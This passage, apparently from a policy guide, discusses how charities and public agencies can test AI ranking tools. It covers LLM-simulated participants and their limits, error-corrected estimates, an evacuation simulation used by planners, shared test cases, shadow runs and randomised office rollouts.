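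Stronger models might do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models tested are small. The benchmark is also noisy, since chance alone could have produced a typical error of up to 14.3 points in Ghana. Qwen3 32B, an open model, came close to the Ghanaian results even without the pilot, but its developers trained it after those results were public, so its training data may have included them. A convincing test of a newer model would need a trial with unpublished results.

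There is a safer way to use simulated people, which is to combine them with real ones and correct for the models' errors:

Estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (actual outcome − predicted outcome) among people with known outcomes

This works much like the doubly robust estimate. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, and in practice researchers add a weight that reduces their influence. In Sweden, the method improved precision by as much as adding up to 15% more participants would have, or about 250 people on top of 1,657. The four-question regression came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain. A charity could therefore get the same precision from a slightly smaller trial, though it would still need to run one.

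### How a simulation can pass a weak test

Researchers often check whether simulated answers look like real ones. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested this approach on climate attitudes and behaviour, and found that realism was a poor guide to whether a simulation correctly estimated an intervention's effect. For example, if 60% of real mothers listen in a normal week, a simulator can reproduce that figure exactly and still be very wrong about the effect of a phone call.

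Even a simulation that matches the effect measured in people may not respond to the intervention at all, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) shows. Suppose a reminder letter raises attendance by 2 percentage points, and researchers accept any simulated effect within 5 points of that. If the simulated people ignore the letter, its simulated effect is 0, and the simulation still passes. Before running the simulation, researchers should check whether an effect of 0 would pass. If it would, they need a stricter margin and probably more human data.

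A model may also recognise a famous experiment and repeat the published result without predicting anything. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, 47.6% of the time, leading models correctly identified the social experiment they were taking part in. The paper also audited 42 studies of simulated societies and found that about 90% broke at least one of six principles for a valid simulation.

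Small models can fail at much simpler tasks. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) replaced a basic coded rule with language models of four sizes. The two larger models passed, but the second-smallest consistently chose the wrong action for one of two types of simulated agent, and the smallest sometimes got stuck. This matters for charities that can't send clients' details to an outside company and might run a small model on their own computers instead.

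### The case for simulated people, and for limits

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model simulations are a promising way to do research. Their strongest evidence is a test by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. In another study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for one to two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model predicted these people's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

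These results are impressive, but they don't answer the question a charity has. The 91% measures how closely the predictions track the differences between experiments. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, a measure based on correlation would still be perfect, but a charity relying on the forecasts would expect twice the benefit it would get. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that strong correlations have occurred alongside exaggerated predictions of effect size.

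The survey also explains why good results so far may not carry over to new policies. In most studies that show high accuracy, the model gives a written answer to a fixed question in a structured setting, and researchers have human answers to compare it with. A forecast for a new policy has no human benchmark. If simulated people react to each other, their errors can build up. For groups that researchers rarely reach, the shortage of data that makes simulation attractive also makes it hard to tell whether the simulation is right.

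In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue for stricter limits, mainly because language models tend to behave like an "average persona" and vary less than real people. Anthis and colleagues give an example from a game in which players pick a number from 11 to 20. Each player scores that number of points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one below the opponent. Language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely and had a median of 17.

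Low variation is a particular problem for testing a ranking system, which relies on differences between people. In the worked example, if a language model gave both types of mother the average chance of re-engaging after a call, 0.325, then 20 calls would bring back 4.5 extra mothers no matter who was called. Ranking would therefore appear to have no benefit in the simulation, although in reality phoning only type A would bring back 8 extra mothers.

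Stereotypes cause the opposite error. Batistoni and colleagues found that, before extra training, three of the four open models predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, a pattern largely absent among the real participants. A simulator with false differences like these would make a ranking based on income look more useful than it is.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulation studies. Fourteen compared their results with human data. All fourteen checked the averages, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found less variation than among people. Wu and colleagues conclude that when the averages are right but the variation is too low, researchers can still draw conclusions about broad patterns in a group. They should be much more cautious about exact percentages and read little into the path of any one simulated person.

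The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm. A charity could use them to try out the wording of a phone script or to look for kinds of client the designers forgot. Deciding whether to launch requires an estimate of the benefit, and neither paper gives a charity good reason to base that estimate on simulated people alone.

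### A simulation that emergency planners used

Li, Das and Shirado, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, built a simulation that influenced real decisions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes their work with a university's emergency planners over about 16 months. In the first version, 100 simulated students reacted to a lockdown announcement and spread rumours online. The planners cared about misinformation but doubted that anyone could check the results, because many real conversations happen in private channels.

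The team switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony, which the planners knew well and could watch. A version with 500 simulated students was too abstract, and the planners listed what it lacked, such as aisles, volunteers and people with limited mobility. After the team added these and raised the number of students to 3,000, the planners began using recordings of the simulation to train volunteers.

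The researchers then watched the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of those attending were family or friends, and the worst crowding occurred near the family seats, where students went to find them. The simulation had included only students leaving alone, and the language model could not correct this because it simulated only the people the designers had included. The final version had nearly 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 generated each agent's actions and speech, while ordinary code moved the agents around the stadium.

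In the simulated severe-weather evacuation, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time it took 80% of people to leave by 23%. Moving the volunteers, one of the planners' first ideas, made little difference. The planners adopted two other proposals, one on how volunteers guide people during a local threat and one to use separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The proposal to open the exit went to a formal feasibility review.

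Li and colleagues think the simulation became useful because the planners could compare it with an event they knew before applying it to one they had never seen. Its mistakes helped too, by prompting the planners to share knowledge they had not thought to mention. The planners also worked on questions they could act on, such as training and procedures.

There is less evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Three planners judged that the simulated crowd matched an ordinary departure, but nobody has compared it with an emergency, when people may behave differently. The 23% figure is therefore a reason to study the exit, which is how the university treated it. A conventional crowd model could probably have tested the exit too. The process was not quick either, with meetings every two to six weeks during active phases. A social programme could copy the method by simulating an ordinary month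 under its existing process, then trying a new ranking only after staff agree that the simulation resembles a real month.

### Sharing simulators, test cases and results

Several agencies can share the fixed cost of a simulator. In the earlier example, a simulator and shadow run cost a charity with 500 clients €100,000, or €200 per client. If ten such charities shared the work and each spent another €5,000 fitting it to its own programme, the cost would fall to €30 per client. They would still have the checked code and the rival rules and, unlike the ARMMAN teams, could easily compare results. In the EU, regulatory sandboxes could give public bodies a place to build a shared simulator.

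Sharing the probabilities as well would save more but remove much of the protection. A call may work well in a city and badly in a village where several families use one phone. And if all ten charities relied on the same wrong figure, they would all make the same mistake. Each charity should therefore estimate the effect of its own calls, or at least run the simulator with a pessimistic value.

Agencies can share test cases too. Suppose ten cities have experts review 2,000 past welfare applications, including those that no caseworker ever investigated. At two hours per file and €32 an hour, the review costs €128,000, or €12,800 per city. That is less than the €19,200 one city would pay to review only the 300 files its own tool flagged. Because the experts review every file, the cities also learn about errors the tool missed, which avoids the selective labels problem.

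The cities would have to agree on what counts as an error and find a lawful way to share the files. They should also keep some cases secret. Otherwise, vendors could adjust their products to the test, or the cases could end up in a model's training data. This happened with the Swedish vaccination trial, which was in the training data of one of the models that Batistoni and colleagues used. A city with many more self-employed applicants than the others would need to add cases of its own, because results could be good on average but poor for that group.

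Reusing another agency's results is cheaper still, and US federal agencies must already reuse assessments of AI performance. How well a result applies elsewhere depends on how the populations differ. A second charity might also have 200 disengaged mothers and 20 calls a week, but only 20 mothers of type A. Calling in list order would reach about two type A mothers and bring back 1.7 extra mothers, while calling only type A would bring back 8. Ranking would therefore bring back 6.3 more mothers than list order, compared with 3.5 more at the first charity.

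The second charity can make this correction from its registration records. But if its type A mothers respond less well to calls, with only a 0.20 chance of re-engaging, the advantage falls to 0.9. The charity could discover the lower response rate only by making trial calls to the mothers it serves.

Bad results are often safer to reuse than good ones. If one city finds that a tool misreads applications from people with two jobs, every other city using it can check for the same fault in an afternoon. A finding that the tool helps may not hold elsewhere, because staff in other cities may use it differently. In the two child-protection trials, for example, staff in Colorado and in Northampton County responded differently to having a risk score.

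### Shadow runs

A shadow run mostly avoids the problem of different populations because the agency tests the system on its own incoming cases. Allegheny County ran one for a model that predicts who will become homeless, which was meant to help the county offer rental assistance before people asked for it. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which the model did at least 20% better than simpler ways of setting priorities.

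In September 2022, researchers used the model to list 100 people at risk and left the county's usual process unchanged. By the following August, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). This was close to the 20% the team expected from earlier tests, although with only 100 people the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 31%. Unlike Smart Check's forecast, this one held up on new cases. The test was also cheap, since the main work was making a list and looking up what happened.

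The saving had a drawback for the people on the list. The usual process picked few of them, so most presumably got no rental assistance while the researchers waited. The shadow run also could not show whether assistance would have kept the 22 out of homelessness, so the team planned a randomised trial to find out. A shorter run would have delayed help less, but fewer people would have become homeless in that time, so the result would have been less certain. If evictions rose sharply the next year, the team would need to check the model again.

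### Introducing a system by lottery

Many agencies introduce new software a few offices at a time anyway, so choosing the order at random adds little cost and makes the later offices a fair comparison group for the earlier ones. Suppose an agency with 20 offices introduces the system in five of them, then in five more every three months. For the first nine months, it can compare offices that have the system with offices still waiting for it. It can also stop before the next group starts if the results are bad.

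Choosing the first offices by lottery is better than asking for volunteers, because offices that volunteer may have more enthusiastic managers or easier caseloads. Randomly chosen offices tend to resemble the ones that will follow, so the result should hold across the agency, though it may not hold for other agencies. The first offices still bear the risk of faults, so the agency should finish the shadow run before they start using the system.

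The weakness of this method is that clients of one office resemble each other, so 100 clients from one place provide less information than 100 from all over. Statisticians adjust for this as follows:

Effective number of clients = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of clients, m is the number per office, and ρ measures how alike clients of the same office are, from 0 to 1. With 20 offices of 100 clients each and a ρ of 0.02, the 2,000 clients provide about as much information as 670 independent clients. With a ρ of 0.65, the value for people in the same village in the Ghanaian vaccination trial, they would provide about as much as 31. An agency can estimate ρ from its own records before the test starts. If ρ is high, randomly assigning individual clients instead of whole offices, as ARMMAN did, gives a much more precise result.

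Good early results can also fade. The Center for Global Development's *Uncertainty in Global Health Interventions* describes a scheme to improve nurses' attendance whose early gains had disappeared 14 months later. Nurses broke the machines, administrators began to excuse every absence, and eventually the nurses saw fewer patients a day than before. A rollout that reached every office within nine months would have ended the comparison too soon to detect this. J-PAL's *Why uncertainty in global health interventions matters* points out that a programme that works on a small scale may also fail when expanded, if its infrastructure can't meet the extra demand.

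An agency can guard against both problems by leaving a few randomly chosen offices on the existing process for another year. This costs little money, but if the system works, the clients of those offices wait a year longer to benefit from it.
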